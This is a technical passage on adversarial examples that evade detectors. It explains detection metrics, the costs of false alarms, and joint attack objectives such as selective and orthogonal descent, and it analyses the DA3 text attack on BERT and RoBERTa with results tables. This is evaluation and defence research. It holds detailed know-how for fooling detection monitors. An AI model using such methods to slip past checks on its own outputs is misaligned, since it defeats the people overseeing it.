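| | ASR | DR at 5% FPR | NASR at 5% FPR | DR at 1% FPR | NASR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 60% | 36% | 20% | 72% |
| Attack B | 60% | 20% | 48% | 5% | 57% |

Attack A now leads by fifteen points. The stricter flagging standard has removed most of B's advantage from looking normal, but B still has a lower ASR.

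Wang and colleagues describe their thresholds as the values at a "99% False Positive Rate" on the training data. Taken literally, this means their detectors would flag 99 of every 100 normal training texts, and presumably nearly every adversarial one. That reading can't be right, because on MRPC with RoBERTa as the victim, the MD detector flagged none of TextFooler's roughly 350 successful examples. They probably mean the 99th percentile of the training scores, which is a 1% false positive rate. The appendix does not clarify this, and the published conference version keeps the same wording.

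If this reading is right, the FPR on new text may still be above 1%. A classifier tends to be more confident on its training examples than on new text, so a confidence threshold that suits the training data can be too strict for new text.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured a larger gap of this kind in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chat model to break its rules. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on a curated set of instructions and then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A related problem, described in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), is that choosing the threshold on the same normal texts used for the evaluation favours the detector. A real defender has to choose the threshold in advance.

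### AUC, fixed FPR and SR@N

The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so a detector that separates texts well at an FPR of 40% but poorly at 1% can still have a high AUC.

Yoo and colleagues report both AUC and the detection rate at a fixed FPR, and the two can rank detectors differently. For TextFooler's attacks on BERT with SST-2, the plain density detector has a higher AUC than FGWS (79.8 against 73.6), but at a 10% FPR it catches only 33.3% of the adversarial examples, while FGWS catches 60.8%. TextFooler's ASR there was 96%, so the implied NASR is about 64% against the density detector and 38% against FGWS.

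*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) fixes the share of attacks caught at 90% and measures the false positive rate (FPR). A high AUC did not guarantee a low FPR, and small differences in AUC could accompany large differences in FPR.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) reports the success rate at N, or SR@N, which is the share of attacks that succeed undetected when the detector's FPR is N%. A 94% SR@5 could mean that 94% of the inputs fool the classifier and the detector flags none of them, or that all of the inputs fool it and the detector flags 6%. SR@N is in effect NASR with the threshold stated. Unlike NASR, it counts targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, but this difference disappears when there are only two labels.

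They report SR@5 because many earlier defences used a 5% FPR, and SR@50 as an extreme upper bound. A detector with a 50% FPR rejects half of all normal input, so an attack that still succeeds against it can evade the detector at any setting a defender could want. For weaker attacks, a curve of NASR against FPR would be more informative than any single point on it.

Even then, two figures are comparable only if they come from similar experiments. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about jailbreaks come from comparing ASRs that aren't comparable. NASR depends on everything that ASR does, such as the victim model, the texts and the constraints on meaning, and also on the detector and its threshold.

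### What false alarms cost

An FPR of 1% sounds low, but its cost depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives one million messages, 100 of which are successful adversarial examples, and its detector has a DR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal messages, which is 9,999. The precision, meaning the share of flagged messages that really are attacks, is

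$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The operator gets 111 false alarms for every real one. Reviewing all the flagged messages at a minute each takes 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Even a perfect DR would leave precision at only 1%. For half of the flagged messages to be attacks, the detector would have to flag no more than about one normal message in 11,000 while catching 90% of the attacks.

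(The terminology is a trap here. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged texts that are normal, and by that definition the detector in this example has a rate of 99.1%.)

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of normal interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, although its AUC is the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar measured result for a detector with an AUC of 87.9, which produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks.

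False alarms also affect some users more than others. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. One detector scored almost perfectly on its own test data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts related to security.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged text. A firm that analyses its customers' reviews can discard 1% of them unread and lose little, unless the discarded reviews have something in common. Blocking a user's message is more serious. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that a popular detector caught 22.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%, and its authors doubt that any provider would want to block that much harmless use. An operator can also check only the decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, which may raise the share of attacks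 among the texts it checks.

Costs like these push many operators towards a low FPR, and a lower FPR means a lower DR and a higher NASR.

### What NASR leaves out

Wang and colleagues compute NASR without checking whether the rewrite still has the same correct label. Gupta and colleagues add this as a third condition, so an attack succeeds only if the victim model is wrong, the detector passes the text, and the correct label has not changed. They tested five attacks on 19 models, using a detector they had trained on TextFooler's output. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, TextFooler's success rate against a large version of GPT-2 fell from 94.9% to 6%.

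Part of that fall occurred because the detector was trained on the same attack it faced. Changed labels were also common. For three of the five attacks, the correct label changed in about 40% of the MNLI rewrites on average, and for BAE it changed in even more. On AG News, the range was 11% to 32%. GPT-4 judged the labels with an estimated error of 10–20%, so the 6% is rough, but an error of that size cannot explain a drop of almost 89 points. In the invented example, if a quarter of attack B's undetected rewrites had changed the correct label, its 48% would fall to 36%.

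A rewrite can also keep its label and pass the detector but look strange to a person. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* therefore uses eight measures, including the increase in grammatical errors, perplexity and human ratings of naturalness. The automatic measures are easy to run, but they only approximate whether a reader would find the text suspicious.

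NASR also leaves out the number of queries an attack needs. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler and PWWS had ASRs of 99% and 97% against BERT on IMDB, but TextFooler needed 558 queries per review and PWWS needed 1,681. Pushing TextFooler's rewrites further past the decision boundary, to make them harder to detect, raised its average against RoBERTa from 625 queries to 786. An attacker who has a copy of the victim model can run these queries privately. Anyone else has to send hundreds of near-identical reviews through the live system, and NASR only measures whether the detector flags the last one.

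Finally, each NASR applies to one detector. On MRPC with RoBERTa, TextFooler's NASR was 94.62% against MD and 35.48% against MSP. If a defender runs both detectors, the joint NASR can't be calculated from the separate ones. For example, A2T, another word-substitution attack, had an ASR of 88.06% against BERT on RTE, with a NASR of 62.69% under MSP and 25.87% under MD. If MD flagged everything that MSP did, the joint NASR would be 25.87%. If the two flagged entirely different texts, it would be 0.5%, or one sentence pair. The joint FPR is also uncertain, and could be as high as 2% if each detector's FPR is set to 1%.

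## Combining the attack goal and the detection goal in one search

To raise its NASR, an attack has to find an altered input that gets a wrong label and also scores below the detector's threshold. Both conditions are simply true or false, so they don't show a search whether it is getting closer. An attacker therefore replaces each condition with a number that changes gradually, and adds the two together:

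$$J(x') = L(x') + \lambda\, s(x').$$

The basic joint objective is the weighted sum $L(x') + \lambda s(x')$, and the search looks for the permitted input $x'$ that minimizes it. The attack loss $L(x')$ falls as the victim model moves towards a wrong label, $s(x')$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much suspicion matters relative to the attack loss.

Researchers worked out most of its problems on image classifiers, where a search can follow gradients. The gradient of $L$ lists how fast $L$ rises as each pixel value increases. Gradient descent moves the image a small step in the opposite direction, trims any pixel change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats.

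Early attacks on undefended classifiers also needed a weight, to balance the error against the size of the alteration. Later attacks removed the weight by fixing a limit on the alteration and searching for the worst error within it. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that this doesn't work against a detector, because the set of images the detector accepts has no simple shape that a search could stay within. The attack therefore needs a weight again, but the theory that justifies such weighted sums covers only convex functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped, and neural networks are not convex.

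### Why λ is hard to set

Take an image with just two pixels. At the current point, let the gradient of the attack loss be $a = (2, 1)$ and the gradient of the detector score be $d = (-1, 1)$. Lowering the first pixel reduces the attack loss but raises suspicion, so the goals conflict. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of $J$ changes the two quantities by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,(a \cdot a + \lambda\, a \cdot d) = -\eta\,(5 - \lambda), \qquad \Delta s \approx -\eta\,(a \cdot d + \lambda\, d \cdot d) = -\eta\,(2\lambda - 1).$$

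The attack loss and the detection loss both fall only if $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 5. Below that range, the image becomes easier to detect with each step, and above it, the victim model's confidence in the correct label rises.

If $a$ is a hundred times shorter and $d$ is unchanged, the workable range for $\lambda$ becomes 0.005 to 0.05, which does not overlap with the old one. Changes of this size occur within a single search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports gradient lengths for cross-entropy, the usual attack loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The length is often 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident, but can be as large as 1 when the top two labels are nearly tied. Most attacks start from a confident, correct prediction and have to pass through a near-tie. A $\lambda$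 that suits the end of the search can therefore let the detector term dominate at the start, and there may be no value that works throughout.

The problem gets worse with more terms. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose designers had tested it with an attack that summed four losses, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr's team suspected that the term for fooling the classifier would dominate and that the other three would hardly affect the result. When an attack like this fails, the failure is only weak evidence that the defence works.

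Even two terms that both concern the classifier can interfere. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Imbalanced Gradients* with one input value that starts at 0 and can move between −2 and 2. Moving left raises the wrong label's logit slowly, while moving right at first lowers the correct label's logit quickly. An attack that uses the sum of the two terms follows the steeper slope to +2, where the classifier still gives the correct label, although the attack would have succeeded at −2. They also tested 17 defended image classifiers and found that this interference made six look more robust than they were. An attack that first pursued the two terms separately lowered the measured robustness of those six by more than 2%.

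Careful tuning can sometimes make the weighted sum work. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed a "honeypot" defence, which trains deliberate weak spots into a classifier. An attack's search tends to run into these weak spots, and the detector flags any image whose internal activations resemble them. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked this defence with a weighted sum and found by hand that a $\lambda$ of 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. The detector's AUC fell from at least 97 against earlier attacks to 46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan, Wenger and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

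### Perturbation waste

An image attack can change the image only by a limited amount, and a search that optimizes a weighted sum of the two goals can use some of that change on a goal it has already met. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0.5. If the search ends at a score of 0.1 with the label still correct, lowering the score that far didn't help, and the attack might have succeeded by using some of that change to fool the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. It also happens when the classifier is very confident in the wrong label but the detector still flags the image.

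A loss can waste effort even without a badly chosen weight. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied has a detector for each class but uses only the one for the class that the classifier predicts. The designers' test attack switched from the classifier to the detectors once the label was wrong, but then tried to evade the detectors for all the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label, changed the input until the classifier just barely predicted it, and then tried to evade only that label's detector. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. This reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate.

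### How Carlini and Wagner chose their losses

Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 how much depends on the form of the loss. Their attack minimises the squared size of the alteration plus a constant $c$ times a loss that compares logits:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ is the lead for $t$ at which the loss stops decreasing. The loss uses logits because a suitable $c$ is roughly one divided by the length of the loss's gradient. That length varies by several orders of magnitude with probabilities, but usually stays within one order of magnitude with logits.

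To include a detector, they treated "adversarial" as one more label. If the classifier has $N$ labels and the detector outputs a logit $Z_D$, which is positive for images it flags, the extra label gets the logit

$$(Z_D(x') + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x')_j.$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. A detector output of 0.5 gives the extra label, "adversarial", a logit of 12, so the combined classifier chooses it. An output of −0.5 gives the extra label a logit of 4, so the combined classifier keeps the original classifier's label. The ordinary attack then runs on this combined classifier without a separate $\lambda$. Because the loss compares the target's logit only with the highest other logit, each step counters whichever is currently the greater obstacle, the correct label or the detector.

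This is how the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, got past the detector network with an average distortion (size of alteration) of 2.31 instead of 2.05. Another defence retrained the classifier itself with an "adversarial" label, and evading it took a distortion of 2.26. Carlini and Wagner describe both increases as about 10%, although the larger is closer to 13%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the increase was less than 5%. A third network, which took the classifier's inner layers as input, raised distortion on CIFAR-10 by 34%, but the alterations remained invisible.

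The same construction failed against a detector based on dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags images whose predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, which on its own would have suggested that it was fairly strong. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits, which left no good value for $c$. When they instead averaged the ordinary logit loss over many fixed random versions of the classifier, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed a distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, close to what people can notice.

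One of the ten detectors resembles the embedding-based detectors for text. It estimates how densely the training data surround an image's embedding, using an average called a kernel density estimate (KDE), and flags images in sparse regions. Carlini and Wagner added the term

$$\ell_{det}(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ on the training images. The term is zero once the embedding is more typical than half of the training set, so the search doesn't spend anything on making it more typical still. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then repaired it with this term. On MNIST the distortion reached 3.81, again close to visible. On CIFAR-10 there was little to repair, because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher density than the originals.

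Combining detectors made attacks harder but did not stop them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes a system that rejects an image if any of three detectors flags it. An attack that targeted the highest of the three detectors' scores still succeeded, but it needed 60% more distortion. Examples built to evade one detector often evaded the others too.

### Selective and orthogonal descent

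Bryniarski and colleagues turned the idea of working on one goal at a time into a general rule. Selective descent uses the gradient

$$\begin{cases} \nabla L(x') & \text{while the victim model gives the correct label,} \\ \nabla s(x') & \text{once it gives a wrong one.} \end{cases}$$

The attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which makes the task harder. The rule has no $\lambda$, and the two gradients can differ in length without one dominating. If a step against the detector restores the correct label, the search goes back to attacking the classifier.

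They say the method never optimises a goal it has already met, but their formula checks only the label. Once the label is wrong, the search keeps lowering the detector score, even below the threshold. This is a sensible precaution if the defender might choose a stricter threshold. But because a wrong label is enough to meet the attack goal, nothing pushes the text far past the victim model's decision boundary. An attack on a system that checks confidence would therefore need to include confidence in $s$.

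Selective descent can stall when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step undoes the previous one. Orthogonal descent reduces this by removing the part of a step that would affect the other goal. While the label is correct, it replaces $a$ with

$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d.$$

Once the label is wrong, $a$ and $d$ swap places. In the two-pixel example, $a \cdot d = -1$ and $d \cdot d = 2$, so

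$$a_\perp = (2, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (1.5,\ 1.5).$$

This vector is at a right angle to $d$, since $1.5 \times (-1) + 1.5 \times 1 = 0$. A step of size 0.1 against the original gradient $a$ lowers the attack loss by about 0.5 and raises the detector score by about 0.1. The same step against $a_\perp$ lowers the attack loss by about 0.45, a tenth less, and leaves the detector score unchanged.

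*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula above to train one network on several tasks. Some printed versions of the formula are slightly wrong. Read by the usual convention, the notation of Bryniarski and colleagues gives (2.4, 1.2) in this example, and Carlini's earlier formula gives about (1.68, 1.32). Neither result is at a right angle to $d$, although both papers describe a step that is. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors against the attack, repeats the notation of Bryniarski and colleagues.

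The correction is exact only for tiny steps, because changing the image changes both gradients. If the gradients point in opposite directions, nothing is left after the projection and the search stops. Orthogonal descent always projects, so it also discards movement that would have helped with both goals, whereas Yu and colleagues project only when the gradients conflict.

### Results on four image detectors

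Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors with full knowledge of each. One was the honeypot defence. Another, dense layer analysis, trains a second classifier on the hidden activations of the original. The third, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, compares the original classifier with a modified version. The fourth comes from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, and uses differences between neighbouring pixels.

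The table gives the success rates in percent, at false positive rates of 5% (SR@5) and 50% (SR@50), with each pixel allowed to change by at most 1% of its range.

| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective, SR@5 | Orthogonal, SR@5 | Selective, SR@50 | Orthogonal, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 50.5 | 93 |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 | 44.1 | 16.3 |
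| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 | not run | 54 |

With changes limited to about 3% per pixel, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran reached at least 99.6% success at the 5% false-positive rate. Neither method is better overall. Orthogonal descent did much better against the honeypot defence at the stricter setting, but selective descent did more than twice as well against dense layer analysis. Orthogonal descent may have done worse there because projection discards some movement, though they didn't test this.

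The honeypot defence's fall from 2% to 100% overstates what the new update rule contributed. Shan and colleagues had designed the defence on the assumption that attackers could not get hold of the detector. They did test better-informed attackers, and before publication they added two attacks by Carlini that broke the basic version. Making the detector read a random 5% of the neurons cut the success of one of these attacks on MNIST from nearly 90% to 40%. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version that includes such randomisation, so they did defeat the repair as well. (Their text gives a success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% false positive rate, but their table has 93%.)

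Their comparison also lacks a well-tuned weighted sum, which Carlini's work on the basic honeypot defence provides. There, switching between the goals and projecting the steps lowered the detector's AUC to 2, compared with 46 for the weighted sum. But even at 46, the detector ranked inputs no better than chance.

The steganalysis result is less certain because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's original parts with a small neural network and smooth approximations. The other three results come from the designers' own code or models, and the designers of the honeypot defence and dense layer analysis confirmed that the attacks worked.

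Weighted sums are still common in tests of image detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a test that tries a range of detector weights, and *GraphRectify* (2026) combines the two goals in all four of its final attacks. The test attack in *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classification loss with no adjustable weight, so the balance between them depends on their relative scales. The tests in *GeoDetect* (2026) include selective descent.

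### Why the methods do not carry over to text

All of these searches rely on small steps, which text doesn't allow. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for the embedding of "dull", but a short step from that embedding leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The nearest usable word may lie in another direction, and far enough away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of the replacement.

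A short text also gives an attacker fewer options than an image does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, so a projection that rules out one direction leaves 3,071. Suppose a short review has four replaceable words, each with five acceptable substitutes. Each word can be kept or replaced, so there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ versions, including the original. An attacker could test all of them and find that none both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

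A substitution also changes every score at once. Replacing "dull" with "leaden" shifts the logits and therefore the confidence, moves the text's embedding, and alters the perplexity of the words that follow. An attacker editing an image could cancel an unwanted effect by blending in a little of another change, but an attacker editing text has to choose between whole words. If one substitute lowers the attack loss by 0.5 and raises suspicion by 0.1, and another lowers the attack loss by 0.1 and suspicion by 0.7, the attacker can't pick a word halfway between them.

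A rough counterpart to selective descent in text is to keep making substitutions after the label flips, as Yoo and colleagues' attackers did. Evading detection damaged their texts, so the image results are weak evidence about how easily text attacks can evade detection.

Continuous relaxation makes small steps possible by searching over probabilities instead of words. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) represents a text as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, gradient descent can smoothly adjust 600,000 numbers. The attack uses an approximation called Gumbel-softmax to keep the gradients usable during the search, then draws actual texts from the table. Its objective adds penalties for high perplexity and for loss of meaning, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language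 Models* (2024) lists a separate weight for each, so the problem of setting $\lambda$ remains. A blend of words can also score well even when none of the texts drawn from it do.

An attacker can instead train a language model to generate the substitutions. The model's output is discrete, but its parameters are continuous, so training can adjust them with a joint objective. *DA3*, by Wang and colleagues, does this with a "data alignment loss" on confidence and embedding distance. Training makes the substitutions less detectable on average but does not guarantee that any particular text will evade detection.

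The simplest method keeps the word-substitution loop and filters the candidates. Before accepting a substitute, the program runs the detector on the altered text and rejects the substitute if the score is too high. This needs no gradients, only access to the detector or a good imitation of it. However, filtering shortens an already short list of candidates, and the same problem weakened the frequency-matched attacks that Mozes and colleagues tried.

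## A loss on confidence and embedding distance

DA3 ("distribution-aware adversarial attack") is an attack on text classifiers that includes confidence and embedding distance in its training. Wang and colleagues presented it at EMNLP 2024. It first trains a language model to suggest replacement words that should make the victim model confidently wrong and keep the text's embedding close to the training data. It then uses the language model in a word-substitution loop much like BERT-Attack's.

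### Training the model that suggests words

DA3 takes its candidates from the victim model itself, with an adapter added, whereas BERT-Attack takes them from a second copy of BERT. The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. The network fills gaps in a text when the adapter is on, and turning the adapter off restores the unchanged victim model, so the attacker needs only one network for both tasks.

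In each training step, DA3 hides up to 30% of the tokens in an ordinary text and runs the text through the adapted network, which produces what Wang and colleagues call an adversarial embedding. The frozen victim model takes this embedding and returns a probability for each label. A loss scores the probabilities and the embedding, and its gradient passes back through the victim model to the adapter, the only part that changes.

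Because the training works on embeddings, it never has to settle on a word.

Training with this loss requires the victim model's parameters and the mean and covariance of its training embeddings. The attacker must also know that the defender checks maximum softmax probability (MSP) or Mahalanobis distance (MD), although the loss does not use the detection thresholds. This is close to perfect knowledge on Carlini and Wagner's scale, so DA3's failures to evade these detectors are not due to the attacker's ignorance of how they work.

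### The data alignment loss

The loss has one part for confidence and one for distance, and DA3 minimises their sum, $L_{DAL} = L_{MSP} + L_{MD}$. Let $x'$ be the altered text, $h'$ its adversarial embedding, $y$ the correct label and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong one. Then

$$L_{MSP} = \sum_{x'} \frac{e^{P(y \mid x')}}{e^{P(y \mid x')} + e^{P(\tilde{y} \mid x')}}, \qquad L_{MD} = \sum_{x'} \log \sqrt{(h'-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h'-\mu)}.$$

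$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings, without a separate mean for each class.

There is no separate attack term, because the confidence term also serves as the attack loss. If the victim model labels a review correctly with 99% confidence, lowering $L_{MSP}$ moves probability from the correct label to the wrong one. At first this makes the text look more suspicious, since MSP falls from 0.99 towards 0.5. Once the label flips, lowering $L_{MSP}$ further raises MSP again, so the term then acts as a detector-aware loss.

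The loss therefore needs a weight only for the distance term, not to balance fooling the classifier against fooling the confidence detector. DA3 fixes that weight at one. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the distance so that its scale is similar to that of the confidence term.

How well this balances the two can be worked out from the formulas. (The calculations here are a reading of the method, not something Wang and colleagues set out.) All four of their datasets have two labels, so if the correct label has probability $p$, the wrong one has $1-p$, and the confidence part for one text becomes

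$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1-2p}}.$$

This equals about 0.73 when the victim model is certain of the correct label and about 0.27 when it is certain of the wrong one. The range is only 0.46 because the formula exponentiates probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of logits, which can be far apart.

The distance part is a logarithm, so it falls by 0.46 when MD is divided by $e^{0.46}$, or about 1.6. Reducing a text's MD from 30 to 19 therefore lowers the loss as much as turning a completely confident correct prediction into a completely confident error. In the more realistic case of a text that has just crossed the boundary, raising the model's confidence in the wrong label from 56% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.16, as does a 15% reduction in MD.

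The confidence part also gives a weak push exactly where an attack starts. Let $z$ be the lead of the correct label's logit over the wrong one's. The slope of the confidence part is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = 2\,\ell(1-\ell)\,p(1-p),$$

which is about 0.0004 when the model is 99.9% confident in the correct label. A standard alternative, cross-entropy with the label flipped, is $-\log(1-p)$. Its slope is $p$, or 0.999 at the same point, about 2,500 times steeper. Near the decision boundary the flipped loss is still steeper, but only by a factor of about four. With no weight to compensate, the distance term can dominate $L_{DAL}$ while the victim model is still confidently right. Hiding some of the tokens may make the model less confident to begin with, which would soften the effect.

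The distance term never switches off, unlike the density term that Carlini and Wagner used on images. If 768-dimensional embeddings were Gaussian, a typical training text would have an MD of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. That fits the plots in Wang et al., where MD runs from about 10 to 50. A text at 28 is already ordinary, but the term keeps pulling it toward the mean, and pulls harder as the text gets closer, because the slope of $\log D$ is $1/D$.

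Wang and colleagues plotted the two parts of the loss during training on SST-2's short film reviews. Both fell overall, but they often moved in opposite directions from step to step, especially early on. They suggest this happens because the distance part resembles the usual gap-filling task. The surest way to keep an embedding normal is to restore the hidden words, and a fully restored text can't fool the victim model.

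The plotted changes are also small, with no curve falling by more than about 0.2 over 5,000 steps. If the curves show averages per text, training reduced MD by 18% at most.

$L_{DAL}$ covers only confidence and embedding distance, so training with it does not penalise the signals that some other detectors use. Zhu and colleagues look for words that resemble replacements, and the detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) masks important words and measures how far the embedding moves.

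### From embeddings back to words

In the second phase, DA3 generates the adversarial text. It ranks the tokens by importance, as BERT-Attack does, and masks the most important one. The adapted model, now frozen, lists words that could fill the gap. DA3 tries them on the victim model and stops as soon as one produces a wrong label. If none does, it moves on to the next token, up to 40% of the text.

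This search doesn't check MSP or MD before it accepts a word, and it stops at the first success rather than looking for a less suspicious one. Any improvement in detectability therefore has to come from the list of candidates, which training has shifted towards words that score well on average. DA3 optimises the joint objective over embeddings and then runs an ordinary attack over words. A good embedding from the first phase may not be close to the embedding of any text the second phase can produce. This too is an interpretation of the method, but it would explain why the detectors still catch a good share of DA3's output. On SST-2 with BERT as the victim, the confidence detector flagged 29.7% of the successful rewrites.

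Filtering the candidates with the detector could close part of this gap but would probably lower the attack success rate (ASR), though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The loss also has no term for meaning or grammar. Wang and colleagues limit the damage to both by changing few words. On SST-2 with BERT, DA3 changed 10.7% of the words, compared with 13.4% for BERT-Attack and 17.6% for TextFooler. DA3 scored 87.8 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original text, between TextFooler's 82.3 and BERT-Attack's 89.9.

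Some of the paper's examples show a problem with how it counts successful attacks. In CoLA, one of the four datasets, the classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. DA3 changed "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and BERT's label changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The paper counts this as a successful attack, but the new sentence is unacceptable, so BERT was right. Another CoLA example contains "the less noticed you should pay to him", which is also bad English.

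Every attack has this problem on a grammar dataset, because almost any clumsy substitution changes the correct label. The success rates on CoLA, which exceed 90% for DA3 and several other attacks, are therefore poor evidence that these attacks produce adversarial examples in the strict sense.

### Results against BERT and RoBERTa

The other datasets were SST-2 and two sentence-pair datasets, RTE and MRPC. Wang and colleagues compared DA3 with five attacks that ignore detectors. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and A2T replace whole words, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger mainly misspell them. The attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, and the detectors used MSP and MD, probably at a 1% false positive rate on the training data.

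The table gives DA3's ASR and its non-detectable attack success rate (NASR) under each detector, next to the best NASR among the other five attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and victim | DA3, ASR | DA3, NASR (MSP) | Best other, NASR (MSP) | DA3, NASR (MD) | Best other, NASR (MD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 77.2 | 54.2 | 57.6 (DeepWordBug) | 75.1 | 91.9 (TextFooler) |
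| CoLA, BERT | 96.6 | 93.7 | 95.6 (TextFooler) | 93.3 | 94.9 (TextFooler) |
| RTE, BERT | 98.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 (DeepWordBug) | 86.1 | 88.1 (DeepWordBug) |
| MRPC, BERT | 99.2 | 74.9 | 72.4 (DeepWordBug) | 93.3 | 91.6 (TextFooler) |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 94.9 | 76.0 | 74.0 (BERT-Attack) | 94.3 | 94.8 (BERT-Attack) |
| CoLA, RoBERTa | 92.6 | 87.6 | 91.4 (BERT-Attack) | 85.9 | 91.0 (BERT-Attack) |
| RTE, RoBERTa | 90.8 | 71.4 | 70.5 (BERT-Attack) | 88.9 | 90.3 (BERT-Attack) |
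| MRPC, RoBERTa | 99.5 | 50.3 | 47.3 (DeepWordBug) | 99.5 | 97.0 (BERT-Attack) |

DA3 has the highest NASR in six of the sixteen comparisons, the second highest in seven and the third highest in three. If we leave out the two attacks that misspell words, because a spell-checker would catch many of their changes, DA3 leads in nine. Wang and colleagues fairly conclude that it gives consistently good results across both victim models. BERT-Attack, by contrast, does well against RoBERTa but poorly against BERT.

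The overall advantage is small, though. Averaged over all sixteen comparisons, DA3's NASR is 81.0% and TextFooler's is 79.1%. TextFooler dates from 2019 and does not account for detectors, so DA3's joint objective, white-box access and training phase add about two points. Some of DA3's leads also amount to only a few texts, such as two sentence pairs out of 217 on RTE with RoBERTa under MSP. The paper reports no spread over repeated training runs, so a lead that small could easily be chance.

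DA3's clearest gain is on MRPC with RoBERTa, where the confidence detector is at its strongest. Dividing NASR by ASR shows that the detector flagged 49.5% of DA3's successful rewrites, compared with 62.5% of TextFooler's and 64.1% of BERT-Attack's. This is the method's intended effect, and it made DA3's NASR about fifteen points higher than the other two methods'.

Even so, the same division gives DeepWordBug, which has no detector-aware term, a lower detection rate (DR) under MSP than DA3 in all eight combinations of dataset and victim. The difference is sometimes tiny (29.70% against 29.74% on SST-2 with BERT) and sometimes large (15.3% against 26.8% on RTE with BERT). A misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments, which may push the classifier's logits far past the boundary in one step. Another possible explanation is that DeepWordBug succeeds mostly on texts that are easy to attack,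 since its ASR is usually lower than DA3's.

The embeddings give some support to the idea behind DA3. Wang and colleagues plotted original and altered SST-2 reviews using t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. BERT-Attack's rewrites are scattered between the positive and negative clusters. DA3's rewrites of positive reviews lie closer to the negative cluster, and the reverse holds for negative reviews, as expected of more confident errors. But t-SNE distorts distances, so we can't use the plot to estimate how many of DA3's rewrites a detector would miss.

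### What each term contributes

To find out which part of the loss matters, Wang and colleagues retrained the attack on BERT with one part removed, and also with two simpler losses. One is flipped-label cross-entropy, discussed above. The other is the negative of ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes the victim model away from the correct label. Neither contains a distance term. These are the results on SST-2, in percent:

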